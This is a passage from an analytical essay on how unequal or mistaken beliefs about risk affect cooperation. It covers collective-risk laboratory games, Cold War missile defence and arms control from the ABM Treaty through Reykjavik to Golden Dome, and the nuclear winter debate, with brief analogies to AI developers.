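In all of these games, players contribute round by round. In *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining* (Mahajan, Kline and Tingley, 2021), 182 American students negotiated in pairs instead. Each player had 100 points, and the pair had to agree on how to split a cost of 100. They took turns making offers. After every refusal there was a 25% chance that the game ended without a deal, in which case each player might lose everything.

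In equal pairs, both players faced a 20% risk of this loss after the first refusal, and the risk grew by 10 percentage points with each further refusal. In unequal pairs, one player's risk started at 5% and grew by 5 points. Turning down the first offer gave that player about a 1 in 80 chance of losing everything, compared with 1 in 20 for the other player.

Pairs with unequal risk reached fewer agreements than pairs with equal risk. The regression in *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity* implies that players accepted 26% of first offers in equal pairs and 15% in unequal ones. By the third offer, the rates were 34% and 16%. When the safer player was also three times as rich, the gap was smaller for first offers but appeared by the third.

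Mahajan and colleagues found that safer players offered more than theory predicts, and that exposed players were more likely to turn down these generous offers, perhaps because they feared being exploited. They conclude that vulnerable parties would do well to compromise more.

But "generous" here means offering more than predicted, and the prediction differs greatly between the two conditions. In an equal pair, the player who starts is predicted to offer to pay about 42 of the 100 points, while a safer player in an unequal pair is predicted to offer only about 17. Someone who offered 42 in both would count as generous in the unequal pair without having given anything extra. The safer players may have kept proposing roughly even splits. It is still to their credit that they didn't use their advantage to pay less. When people in Gampfer (2014) could make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal,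 they offered less to partners who were more vulnerable.

### Why do the results conflict?

The effect of unequal risk is easiest to see when the distribution of money is the same in both of the conditions compared.

| Experiment | Money | Success with equal risk | Success with unequal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | Safer players richer | 62% | Considerably lower |
| Waichman and colleagues | Equal | 38% | 67% |
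| Waichman and colleagues | Safer players richer | 57% | 59% |
| Reindl | Equal | 80% | 64% |
| Reindl | Safer players richer | 73% | 100% |
| Mahajan and colleagues (first offers accepted) | Equal | 26% | 15% |
| Mahajan and colleagues (first offers accepted) | Safer players richer | 31% | 24% |

Burton-Chellew's groups did much worse when the rich were safe than when the rich were at risk, probably because the people with the most money had the least to fear. But wealth can't explain why the studies disagree. Three teams ran the contribution game with rich, safe players and poor, exposed ones. Cooperation collapsed in one study, didn't change in another, and in the third every group succeeded.

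Communication might account for part of this. Reindl's players twice announced how much they intended to pay in the remaining rounds, while Burton-Chellew's players could not. In an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011), in which only money was unequal, 50% of equal groups and 20% of unequal groups succeeded without communication, and exchanging pledges closed much of the gap. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt about the group's prospects, though free riders ignored these messages. Talking would help if the main difficulty is agreeing on who pays what. But unequal risk did not hurt the results of Waichman's players, who could only see each other's payments.

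The kind of safety that players had may explain the results better. Waichman and Reindl varied the size of the loss. When a disaster came, it hit everyone, and even the luckier players lost a good deal. Burton-Chellew and Mahajan varied the chance of losing everything, so a safer player was more likely to escape unharmed while the others were ruined. Perhaps people who are certain to be hurt feel that they share a problem with everyone else, even if others would be hurt more, and people who might escape do not. This explanation fits the pattern in the table fairly well, but there are only four experiments, they also differ in other ways, and none compares the two kinds of safety directly.

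If it is right, the form of a government's belief about surviving a war matters. A government that expects to lose 20% of its population while its enemy loses 40% might still feel it shares the danger, but a government that thinks it has a good chance of intercepting every missile might not.

The experiments also differed in total risk. Waichman and Reindl made some players safer and others less safe, but kept the average risk the same. In the unequal pairs of Mahajan and colleagues, the more exposed player faced the same risk as everyone in the equal pairs, and the other player faced less. This lower total risk could have made the unequal pairs slower to agree even if it had been evenly divided, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inequality. It is arguably still the more relevant comparison for a country deciding whether to build shelters, because shelters make one side safer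 without making anyone else less safe.

How much players gain from cooperating also matters. Waichman and colleagues set the payoffs so that reaching the target was worth no more, on average, than contributing nothing. In a pilot study where success was clearly worth more, nearly every group reached the target, whether or not its members were equally exposed. Unequal exposure might therefore matter only when cooperation is barely worth its cost. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since 87% of their equal-risk groups succeeded and unequal risk still seriously harmed cooperation.

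Some of the conflict between these results is probably noise. Reindl had 10 or 11 groups in each condition and Waichman had 21 or 22, so a few stubborn players can shift a success rate by ten percentage points. Ignorance of the risks can't explain the conflict, because the players in these games knew their own exposure and everyone else's.

### Buying protection for oneself

In the games described so far, each player's exposure is fixed. Governments can often reduce their exposure by stockpiling vaccines or building sea walls, but they can't then spend that money on preventing the disaster.

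In *Individual Solutions to Shared Problems Create a Modern Tragedy of the Commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019), group members could pay towards a joint solution to a problem or buy one that worked only for themselves. The private option undermined the joint one, even though solving the problem together would have been cheaper.

A player might buy private protection because it is a good deal or because they can't rely on the others. *Reducing Strategic Uncertainty Increases Group Protection in Collective Risk Social Dilemmas* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 participants that separates these motives. Some players, called "providers", could protect either themselves alone or the whole group. The others, called "beneficiaries", could not protect themselves. For example, an upstream landowner who could flood a field to save a city is a provider, and the city's residents are beneficiaries.

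In the basic version, the beneficiaries could take no action. In a second version, they could send the providers money to compensate them for protecting everyone. In a third, both sides could make non-binding pledges. In a fourth, there was only one provider and one beneficiary, so the provider did not have to worry about whether other providers would do their part.

Providers protected the whole group more often when they had less reason to worry about each other. If they had cared only about the cost to themselves, removing the other providers should not have made so much difference, so some of the self-protection in the basic version must have come from distrust. A government's spending on its own defences may therefore not reveal why it isn't cooperating. It might feel safe and have lost interest in cooperation, or it might have wanted to cooperate and given up on the others.

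Payments from the beneficiaries were as effective as removing the uncertainty. They change the providers' incentives, so they should work even on providers who feel no obligation to anyone. This is encouraging where exposure really is unequal, although the exposed side needs something to pay with. In a laboratory game on geoengineering, which belongs with climate bargaining, a single player can change the outcome for everyone.

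### Does it matter why someone is safe?

Malthouse and colleagues tested whether players cooperate less when they have earned a lower risk of loss. They recruited 164 people online and put them in groups of four. Each player had £10, and each group needed to contribute a total of £24. If a group fell short, two members had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90% chance.

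All players first spent five minutes adding up numbers. In about half of the groups, the two best scorers got the lower risk. In the rest, a lottery decided who got it. Among the lottery groups, 76% (16 of 21) reached the target, compared with only 40% (8 of 20) of the groups in which scores decided. Both the safer and the more exposed players paid less in the early rounds if their risk depended on their score.

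In Malthouse and colleagues' experiment, as in Waichman's, safer players paid almost as much as exposed ones, an average of £5.18 compared with £5.54. The safer players had only £5 to lose on average, so they paid slightly more than their own exposure justified. The experiment had no groups with equal risk, so it does not show whether unequal risk raises or lowers success, but it does show that identical risks can lead to very different results.

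The reason is less clear. Malthouse and colleagues expected that people who had earned their safety would feel entitled to it and think it fair to pay less. But when asked what each side ought to contribute, players who had competed for the safe positions gave nearly the same answers as players in the other groups, and they still paid less. The competition itself may have made them less friendly to each other.

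If the effect is real, it is relevant to a control belief. A developer that thinks it is safe because its engineers are better than its rival's is like a player who won the arithmetic contest, and it may be less willing to make sacrifices than a country protected by an ocean. The experiment can only hint at this, because the players who won really were safer, whereas the developer may be wrong about its safety.

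### What do the games say about mistaken beliefs?

Experiments with unequal risk show very little about how mistaken beliefs about exposure affect cooperation. The experimenter assigns and announces each player's exposure, so nobody can misjudge it, through overconfidence or otherwise.

Some of the experiments do record other self-serving judgments. Before her players knew their positions, Reindl asked them what each group member ought to pay. Members of successful groups later paid about that much. Members of failed groups paid less than they had called fair, starting in the first round, before anyone could have provoked them. Malthouse and colleagues asked a similar question after players knew their positions and found a small bias. Players thought people in their own position should pay £5.26 and people in the other position £5.57. If people shade their judgments of fairness in their own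 favour, they may do the same when judging danger. That would be a different mistake, though, and evidence about the danger might correct it more easily.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues came closer to measuring a belief about danger by giving players a questionnaire after the game. Players who were more sceptical about climate change had cooperated less. This is weak evidence that people who don't believe in a danger won't help prevent it, because the players knew the exact risk in the game, and their doubts about the real climate had no bearing on it. The sceptics may have been less trusting or less generous in general. A correlation between a government's scepticism and its refusal to cooperate would be just as ambiguous.

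Computer simulations can include differences in perceived risk because the programmer sets the players' beliefs. Merhej, Santos and colleagues presented such a model at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2022. Their simulated players learned by trial and error whether to contribute, and mixing players who perceived different levels of risk tended to reduce cooperation. This fits the arithmetic of the original game, in which anyone with little to lose should refuse to pay an equal share. But these simulated players learn only from their own payoffs, whereas the students in Kiel and Rostock with less to lose paid nearly an equal share anyway, apparently because they thought it was fair. The simulation is a better guide to governments if governments care less about fairness than students do, which seems likely, though these experiments cannot establish it.

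In a newer version of the game, Milinski and Stefania Innocenti tested something close to whether experience corrects players who underrate a danger. Groups of six again played for ten rounds, and even repeated climate damage did not reliably make them act together, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*. So a disaster that corrected everyone's beliefs might still not end free-riding.

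With real dangers, people also may not know how much they must contribute to prevent disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that players still cooperated when they did not know how much damage a disaster would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much the group had to contribute to prevent it. Players who know the target can each see that the group will fail without their share, but when the target is unknown, one player giving a little less probably makes no difference, and the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows how much restraint would make powerful AI safe, so AI developers could fail to cooperate for this reason even if they agreed about their exposure.

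The collective-risk game doesn't allow for a control belief either. A euro in the fund reduces the danger by the same amount whoever pays it, and no player can make the disaster less likely by getting something before the others do. The only advantage a player can gain over the others is a few euros saved. These experiments therefore test the effect of being more likely to survive, but they can't test the race models' more worrying prediction that a player who trusts itself more than its rival may race harder as the disaster gets worse.

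A direct test would not be hard to design. The experimenter could give each player private, slightly misleading clues about their own risk and ask for an estimate of it before the player pays anything. The experimenter could then check whether players who wrongly think they are safe act like players who are safe, and whether they act differently once they learn the truth. To test a control belief, two players could compete to operate a risky device, with the chance of an accident depending on the operator's skill. The experimenter would increase the loss from an accident and see whether players who rate their own skill highly become more willing to leave the device alone or more determined to get to it first.

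## What happened when a nuclear power sought protection for itself?

Players in most of the laboratory games could not change their exposure, but nuclear powers have tried to reduce theirs through missile defence (shooting down incoming missiles) and civil defence (shelters and evacuation plans). A government that expects these defences to work also expects to lose less in a war, so it sees less to gain from limits on weapons.

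When a nuclear power builds defences against missiles, its rival has more to fear, even if the defences are poor. Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads and its enemy builds a shield that can stop 200. The shield is nearly useless against an all-out attack, since 1,800 warheads get through. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 90% of the warheads on the ground, only 200 remain for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all. The country may respond by building more missiles, or by planning to launch them at the first warning. Disarmament makes the problem worse. If the country had only 500 warheads, the enemy would need to destroy just 60% of them to be equally safe.

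Two enemies may therefore choose to stay vulnerable to each other's attacks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did by treaty in 1972.

### How did two enemies agree to stay undefended?

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, according to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American briefing on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). In June President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official summary of the talks, records Johnson as saying he had held back full development of an American system so the two governments could talk first. Over lunch his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons.

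Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the main cause of tension. McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, which shocked Kosygin, who thought the American approach "commercial". But cost was central to McNamara's case. If an extra warhead costs less than the means to stop it, a rival can cancel out any shield by buying more missiles, and both countries spend more without becoming safer.

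Kosygin also said he saw little prospect for disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. The war was still going on when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, so it cannot have been an absolute obstacle. The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976.

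In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of arms control, said that the Soviets refused to limit missile defences until the Senate narrowly voted to fund an American system, and then agreed because they feared the better American technology. Another influence, according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), was Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed major spending on missile defence and on whom Brezhnev relied heavily. Under either explanation, the Soviet leaders only had to doubt that they would gain from a contest in missile defence; they did not have to trust the Americans.

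### Did Soviet leaders expect to survive a nuclear war?

Pipes thought the Soviet Union had never accepted mutual vulnerability. In 1976 he led Team B, a group of outside experts the CIA director had appointed to challenge the agency's estimates. The following year he argued in *Commentary* magazine that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society" from a nuclear war.

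His evidence was mostly Soviet military writing and Soviet preparations. The government had shelters for its leaders, evacuation plans for the population, and the only working missile defence in the world. It had also kept building heavy missiles after catching up with the United States in 1969. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) gave his view some support, attributing the renewed Soviet emphasis on civil defence partly to a conviction that it would help the country survive and partly to a wish to instil patriotism and discipline.

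The best evidence against Pipes comes from interviews with former Soviet defence officials, used in a 1995 study by the Pentagon contractor BDM and summarised by Burr and Savranskaya. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether it was "definitely an exercise". Official ideology held that the country could survive, but according to the BDM study no one in the leadership believed this.

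BDM's analysts instead attributed the missile build-up to Soviet officials' fear of an American first strike and to a defence industry powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed forces requested. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, the industry objected that this would cause unemployment.

The interviews are better evidence of what the leaders privately believed than doctrine and shelters are. A government may build shelters because it expects to survive, or because it fears an attack and wants to save whatever it can. Still, retired officials may remember themselves as more peaceable than they were, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by its conclusions about the industry. Fritz Ermarth took a middle position in the CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*. He thought the Soviet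 Union sought the ability to survive and win if deterrence failed, and that it hoped this effort would also help prevent war. Even Pipes said in 1986 that the superpowers could avoid war without a treaty "because we know, on both sides, how destructive these weapons are".

Soviet preparations alarmed Americans, whatever the motive behind them. A 1976 U.S. congressional hearing opened with a warning about growing rumours of a "civil defense gap". In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) considers the Soviet missile build-up and the sense of vulnerability it caused in the United States a key reason for the return to confrontation. Pipes told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that a later government panel reached conclusions similar to Team B's, and that President Carter responded with a directive to prepare to fight a nuclear war.

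If the BDM interviews are right, the United States was reacting to a belief in surviving nuclear war that Soviet leaders did not hold. A government can therefore lose the benefits of restraint because its rival mistakenly thinks that the government feels safe. This kind of distrust can arise even when neither side is overconfident.

### What went wrong at Reykjavik?

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield based partly in space. He met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. In the last session they discussed halving their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and eliminating the rest by the end of 1996. Reagan then said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed, according to the American record, the State Department's *Cold War* (1986).

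Reagan and Gorbachev were also willing to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. But Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI testing to laboratories during that time, whereas Reagan wanted to allow any testing the treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what it permitted.

Reagan compared the shield to a gas mask. He argued that even if the superpowers destroyed their missiles, a madman could build new ones later. He offered to make the system available to the Soviet Union and asked why anyone should mind a defence against weapons that no longer existed.

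Gorbachev was more worried about the years when the weapons would still exist. He said a space-based system would let the United States destroy the Soviet Union's offensive forces while both sides were making deep cuts. As in the example of the 500 warheads, a shield that could not stop a large arsenal might stop whatever survived a first strike on a small one.

Both leaders also had to think of their critics at home. Reagan said he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and the right wing was already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev expected Moscow to call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space, according to the Soviet record (the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*). They left without an agreement. "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," Reagan wrote in a diary entry that Klein quotes.

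### Was it the shield or distrust?

Neither leader was confident that SDI would work. Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States might never build it, perhaps because of the expense. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat it cheaply. So Reagan refused the deal because he hoped for protection in the future, not because he already felt safe.

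Reagan made the demand because he believed in protection. Without that belief, the two sides would have had much less to argue about in the final session. Soviet distrust made the demand unacceptable. The system would have threatened Gorbachev much less if he had believed the offer to share it, but he scoffed that the Americans would not even share milking machines. His adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust".

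The Soviet position soon softened. By 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, was discussing a proposal to allow tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. In February 1987 it stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on a settlement over SDI. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, had recommended this in a memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019). His argument was mainly about American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought only a major initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office.

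Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December, although Reagan had not given up SDI. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846, and each let the other's inspectors in. The American ambassador, Jack Matlock, described the new Soviet openness to inspection as a symbol of growing trust.

The treaty shows that one side's wish for a shield does not block every agreement. But it did not cover long-range missiles, which SDI was supposed to stop. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is a better test because it reduced long-range weapons. In 1989 the Soviet government had dropped its demand that missile defence be settled first, although the Americans had not abandoned SDI. By then the two governments trusted each other more. But greater trust can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet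 Union also badly needed to save money and the shield looked less likely to arrive.

### The case for a shield

Supporters of missile defence see protection as a duty. Reagan thought it peculiar that his country did not have "a single defense against a nuclear attack". Mutual vulnerability requires a government to leave its people exposed and rely on a rival's fear of retaliation to keep them alive. That fear might not prevent an accident or restrain a reckless leader. If deterrence failed once, a shield that stopped only some of the missiles could save millions of people.

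The American strategist Fred Iklé made a related argument in the 1970s, in an exchange with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky that is summarized in the Congressional Record. Iklé objected to a strategy of answering an attack with an immediate, massive strike on the enemy's civilians, and hoped for an alternative. Panofsky replied that the United States had other ways to respond, but that neither technology nor strategy could end the "mutual hostage relationship".

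Pipes argued that defences could also discourage a first strike, because the attacker would not know how many warheads would get through. His argument is most convincing for a shield around missile silos, which preserves a country's ability to retaliate but leaves its cities exposed. Such a shield should worry only a rival who is thinking of striking first. The North Dakota site was a defence of this kind.

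The duty to protect people is a good reason to want a missile shield, but if a rival can add warheads more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, the public pays for the shield and remains as exposed as before. A shield makes more sense against a country such as North Korea, which has few missiles and little money to build more.

### From the end of the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

President George W. Bush cited the danger from such countries, and from terrorists, when he announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Weeks before the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, he and Bush signed a treaty to cut their countries' deployed warheads. In 2010 the New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, although the United States by then had interceptors in Alaska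 and California. There were only a few dozen, too few to matter much against Russia's arsenal.

In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons that could evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He may have wanted some of them anyway, but one would expect a rival worried about interceptors to build a missile that can fly around them.

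Golden Dome, which President Trump presented in May 2025, is far more ambitious: it is supposed to protect the whole country, partly with interceptors in space. That September, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He said that American plans for missile defence, in particular, could upset the arrangement. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of extending its limits.

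Golden Dome is probably not the main reason for this failure. Russia had already suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and Trump wanted future limits to include China, whose arsenal is growing. Distrust and China's buildup would have made a new agreement difficult even without Golden Dome.

Much of Golden Dome is still a plan. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that it could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and leading senators doubt that it will work (Novelly 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). In November a Republican-led Senate committee slashed a $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill, complaining that paying for it through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, threatened its success (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's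 deputy director said that work was continuing with money already committed (Minadeo 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

New missiles can take a decade or more to develop, so Russia and China have to prepare now for a shield that the United States might have in the 2040s. The United States could therefore provoke a build-up even if it never finishes the shield.

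## Did nuclear winter persuade governments that nobody could win?

In 1983 five American scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze crops across the northern hemisphere, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, a country could lose its own harvest to smoke from the enemy cities it had set on fire, even if it destroyed all the enemy's missiles on the ground or stopped the warheads with a missile shield.

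A government that believed in nuclear winter would have had much less reason to expect to come through a nuclear war better than its rival. Washington and Moscow both paid attention to the idea, but there is little evidence that either changed its plans because of it.

### How could burning cities cool the planet?

The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by breaking gas lines and short-circuiting wires. In a city with plenty to burn and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and sends it up in one hot column, carrying soot with it. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere, which begins about ten kilometres up, has almost no rain, and soot that gets there can stay for years. The soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher, while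 the ground below cools.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the calculation into five steps: how the war is fought, what burns, how much smoke the fires produce, how high the smoke rises, and how it spreads. Every step is uncertain, and nobody can test the whole calculation.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982. Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan made nuclear winter famous with a study in *Science* in December 1983, known as TTAPS from their initials. In its main scenario, the superpowers exploded about 10,400 weapons with a total force of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. Average land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month and stayed below normal for most of a year.

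The more surprising result was that a much smaller war, with a thousand weapons totalling only 100 megatons all exploded over cities, also had severe effects on the climate. A far larger attack that spared cities had less effect, so the choice of targets mattered more than the total explosive force.

The TTAPS model was crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold enough heat to lessen any cooling, especially near coasts. The TTAPS paper acknowledged these simplifications.

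### Could an attack be suicide without retaliation?

Carl Sagan, the best known of the five, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that winter that a superpower could ruin itself by attacking first, even if it destroyed every weapon its rival had and suffered no retaliation. If its explosions set enough cities on fire, the smoke would circle the hemisphere and ruin its own farms within weeks. Supporters of this argument now call the result "self-assured destruction", according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025).

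Sagan estimated that between 500 and 2,000 warheads would be enough to cause a nuclear winter. The superpowers had more than 50,000 between them. He wanted to cut the world's arsenals below the threshold, so that no leader or faulty machine could cause the catastrophe, and called this "elementary planetary hygiene".

His argument discourages retaliation as well as a first strike, because a country that burns its attacker's cities adds to the smoke over its own survivors. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) noted that if the threshold was real, a threat to retaliate with a large number of weapons would lose its meaning. The prospect of nuclear winter could therefore make an attacker more cautious, or it could make him doubt that his victim would hit back.

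The threshold was also a poor target for negotiators. The amount of smoke depends on which cities burn, in what season and in what weather, so no single number of warheads is safe. Like players in the laboratory games who did not know their target, a government asked to give up its 2,001st warhead could have said that one more made no difference.

### What did American officials conclude?

Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and explain what it meant for policy. In his March 1985 reply, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, the defence secretary accepted that smoke and dust might cool the northern hemisphere but said that nobody could predict by how much or for how long (Weinberger, 1985).

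Doubt was reasonable, because researchers working for the department had studied 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and estimated that wildfires would produce 30 to 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, depending on the month. But this did not settle the matter, because cities were the greater worry. In December 1984, a National Academy of Sciences committee had reported that, despite the uncertainties, there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone.

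Weinberger concluded that existing American policy was sound. He argued that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads would start fewer fires, and that better communications would help to keep a war limited. The Strategic Defense Initiative, he said, would destroy warheads before they exploded, and even a simple version might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. Civil defence planners would wait for better science. His department was spending $1.5 million on its own nuclear winter research that year.

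The argument for the shield applies only to warheads headed for the United States. American warheads would still explode over the Soviet Union, and Sagan argued that those alone might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. Weinberger replied that American strategy did not target civilians and tried to spare them. That would reduce the smoke only if the military and industrial targets were far from anything that would burn, and many were in or near cities.

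He had better reason to reject some people's argument that nuclear winter would deter the Soviet Union by itself and so let the United States relax. It could deter Soviet leaders only if they believed in it, and he had no way of knowing whether they did. If only one government thinks that a nuclear attack is suicidal, nuclear winter won't deter the other.

Governments have a reason to keep quiet about nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues point out that if the United States publicised the danger, its enemies might decide it was too frightened of the consequences to use its nuclear weapons. Official silence is therefore weak evidence that officials don't believe in nuclear winter.

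### What did Soviet leaders believe?

Soviet spokesmen expressed no doubt in public about nuclear winter. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet researcher on the subject, said in April 1984 that even 100 megatons would end the human race or reduce it to something below prehistoric life. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists admitted in private that large uncertainties remained and that their errors had exaggerated the effects. They had run a borrowed American climate model with the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, while TTAPS had assumed 100 to 300 million.

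The CIA thought the main purpose of Soviet research on nuclear winter was to persuade Western scientists, and through them Western voters, that the United States should disarm. It did not know what Soviet leaders believed about nuclear winter. It expected no change in Soviet weapons programmes, partly because the science was unconvincing and partly because Soviet leaders saw no sign that the Americans were changing their own programmes.

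*Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, compared these warnings with what the Soviet government told its own people. In April 1984 Radio Moscow asked Lev Semeyko, a military specialist, why the Soviet Union was still building shelters if a nuclear war would end civilisation. Semeyko answered that full protection was impossible, but that citizens expected their government to show concern for their lives and that the country's defence required an effective civil defence system. A directive that July told civil defence instructors that knowledge of modern weapons "must not morally disarm our people".

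Goure found no sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence, and concluded that the Soviet campaign about it was propaganda. He used only published material, so he could not rule out secret research. Former officials later said that the Soviet leadership did not expect to survive a nuclear war, so the shelters are not evidence that it did.

Food stocks would have been a better test of whether Soviet leaders took nuclear winter seriously. The CIA noted that Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of survival, long enough for the worst of the radioactive fallout to pass. A nuclear winter could destroy a whole year's harvest, so a large increase in emergency food stocks would have been an early sign that they did.

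By the same test, the American government did not take nuclear winter seriously either. It too warned that nuclear war would be a disaster, but kept modernising its weapons and did not change its civil defence plans. Each government could point to the other's inaction to justify its own. This is how cooperation fails in a trust game, although both governments may simply have doubted the science.

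### Did nuclear winter change Gorbachev's mind?

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, said in a 2000 interview that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us" to act. Some nuclear winter scientists have gone further and claimed that their work helped end the arms race. Scouras and colleagues call such claims speculative and find no definitive evidence for them.

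Gorbachev knew his own motives better than anyone, but he was speaking some fifteen years later, and saving life on Earth is a more flattering motive to remember than the country running out of money. His record fits the claim only in part. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, which would have removed the danger, but the treaties he signed fell far short of that. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty let each side keep 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, several times the top of Sagan's range for the whole world.

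Soviet leaders also had enough reason to fear nuclear war before 1983, as Brezhnev's alarm at the 1972 exercise suggests. Nuclear winter probably gave Gorbachev another argument for something he already wanted to do. It may have mattered to him less as new information than as a way to persuade others at home and abroad.

Reagan also talked about nuclear winter. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, he recalled how a volcanic eruption had ruined the summer of 1816 and wondered what a nuclear war would do. But Scouras and colleagues note that he used nuclear winter to justify his missile shield, which he had announced before TTAPS appeared.

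### Could planners avoid the winter without disarming?

A government that believed in nuclear winter could keep its weapons and look for ways to fight a nuclear war that made less smoke. In *Nuclear winter*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Romero (1984) considered how leaders would change their strategy if they accepted the TTAPS findings. He expected them to stop planning direct attacks on cities and to fight in smaller stages, which would make a war longer. Eventually, low-yield warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding might let them fight without affecting the climate. He thought most of these changes were coming anyway and that the findings would only speed them up.

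In a second RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) argued that it would no longer make sense to distinguish battlefield weapons from long-range ones, since a limited war in Europe might also affect the climate. America's European allies would have a new reason to doubt that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The United States might also intervene more in other countries that could build nuclear weapons, to prevent wars between them.

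Cleaner weapons would spare many people in a nuclear war, including people in countries outside the conflict. But they would also remove the penalty that Sagan thought would restrain an attacker. If they halved the harm and doubled the chance that someone used them, each side's exposure would be unchanged, though nobody knows how large either effect would be.

Similarly, halving the number of weapons might reduce the smoke by much less than half. Scouras and colleagues expect that a country relying on the threat to destroy cities would give up its other targets first. It might also put bigger warheads on the missiles it kept.

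Almost everyone took nuclear winter as support for the policy they already preferred. Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of the debate, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, describes hawks using the findings to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons and missile defence, while doves used them to argue for arms control or complete disarmament. Only a smaller group in the centre responded more flexibly.

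### Who had the most to learn from it?

John Ahearne of the research institute Resources for the Future suggested in its magazine, Resources, that these reactions depended on what people already believed about nuclear war. To anyone who thought such a war could be won, nuclear winter showed that a first strike could rebound on the attacker, though Ahearne was not sure such people existed. Those who expected a global cataclysm took it as proof. Most officials in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union already expected a war to destroy their own countries, so in his view nuclear winter gave them little reason to change their policies.

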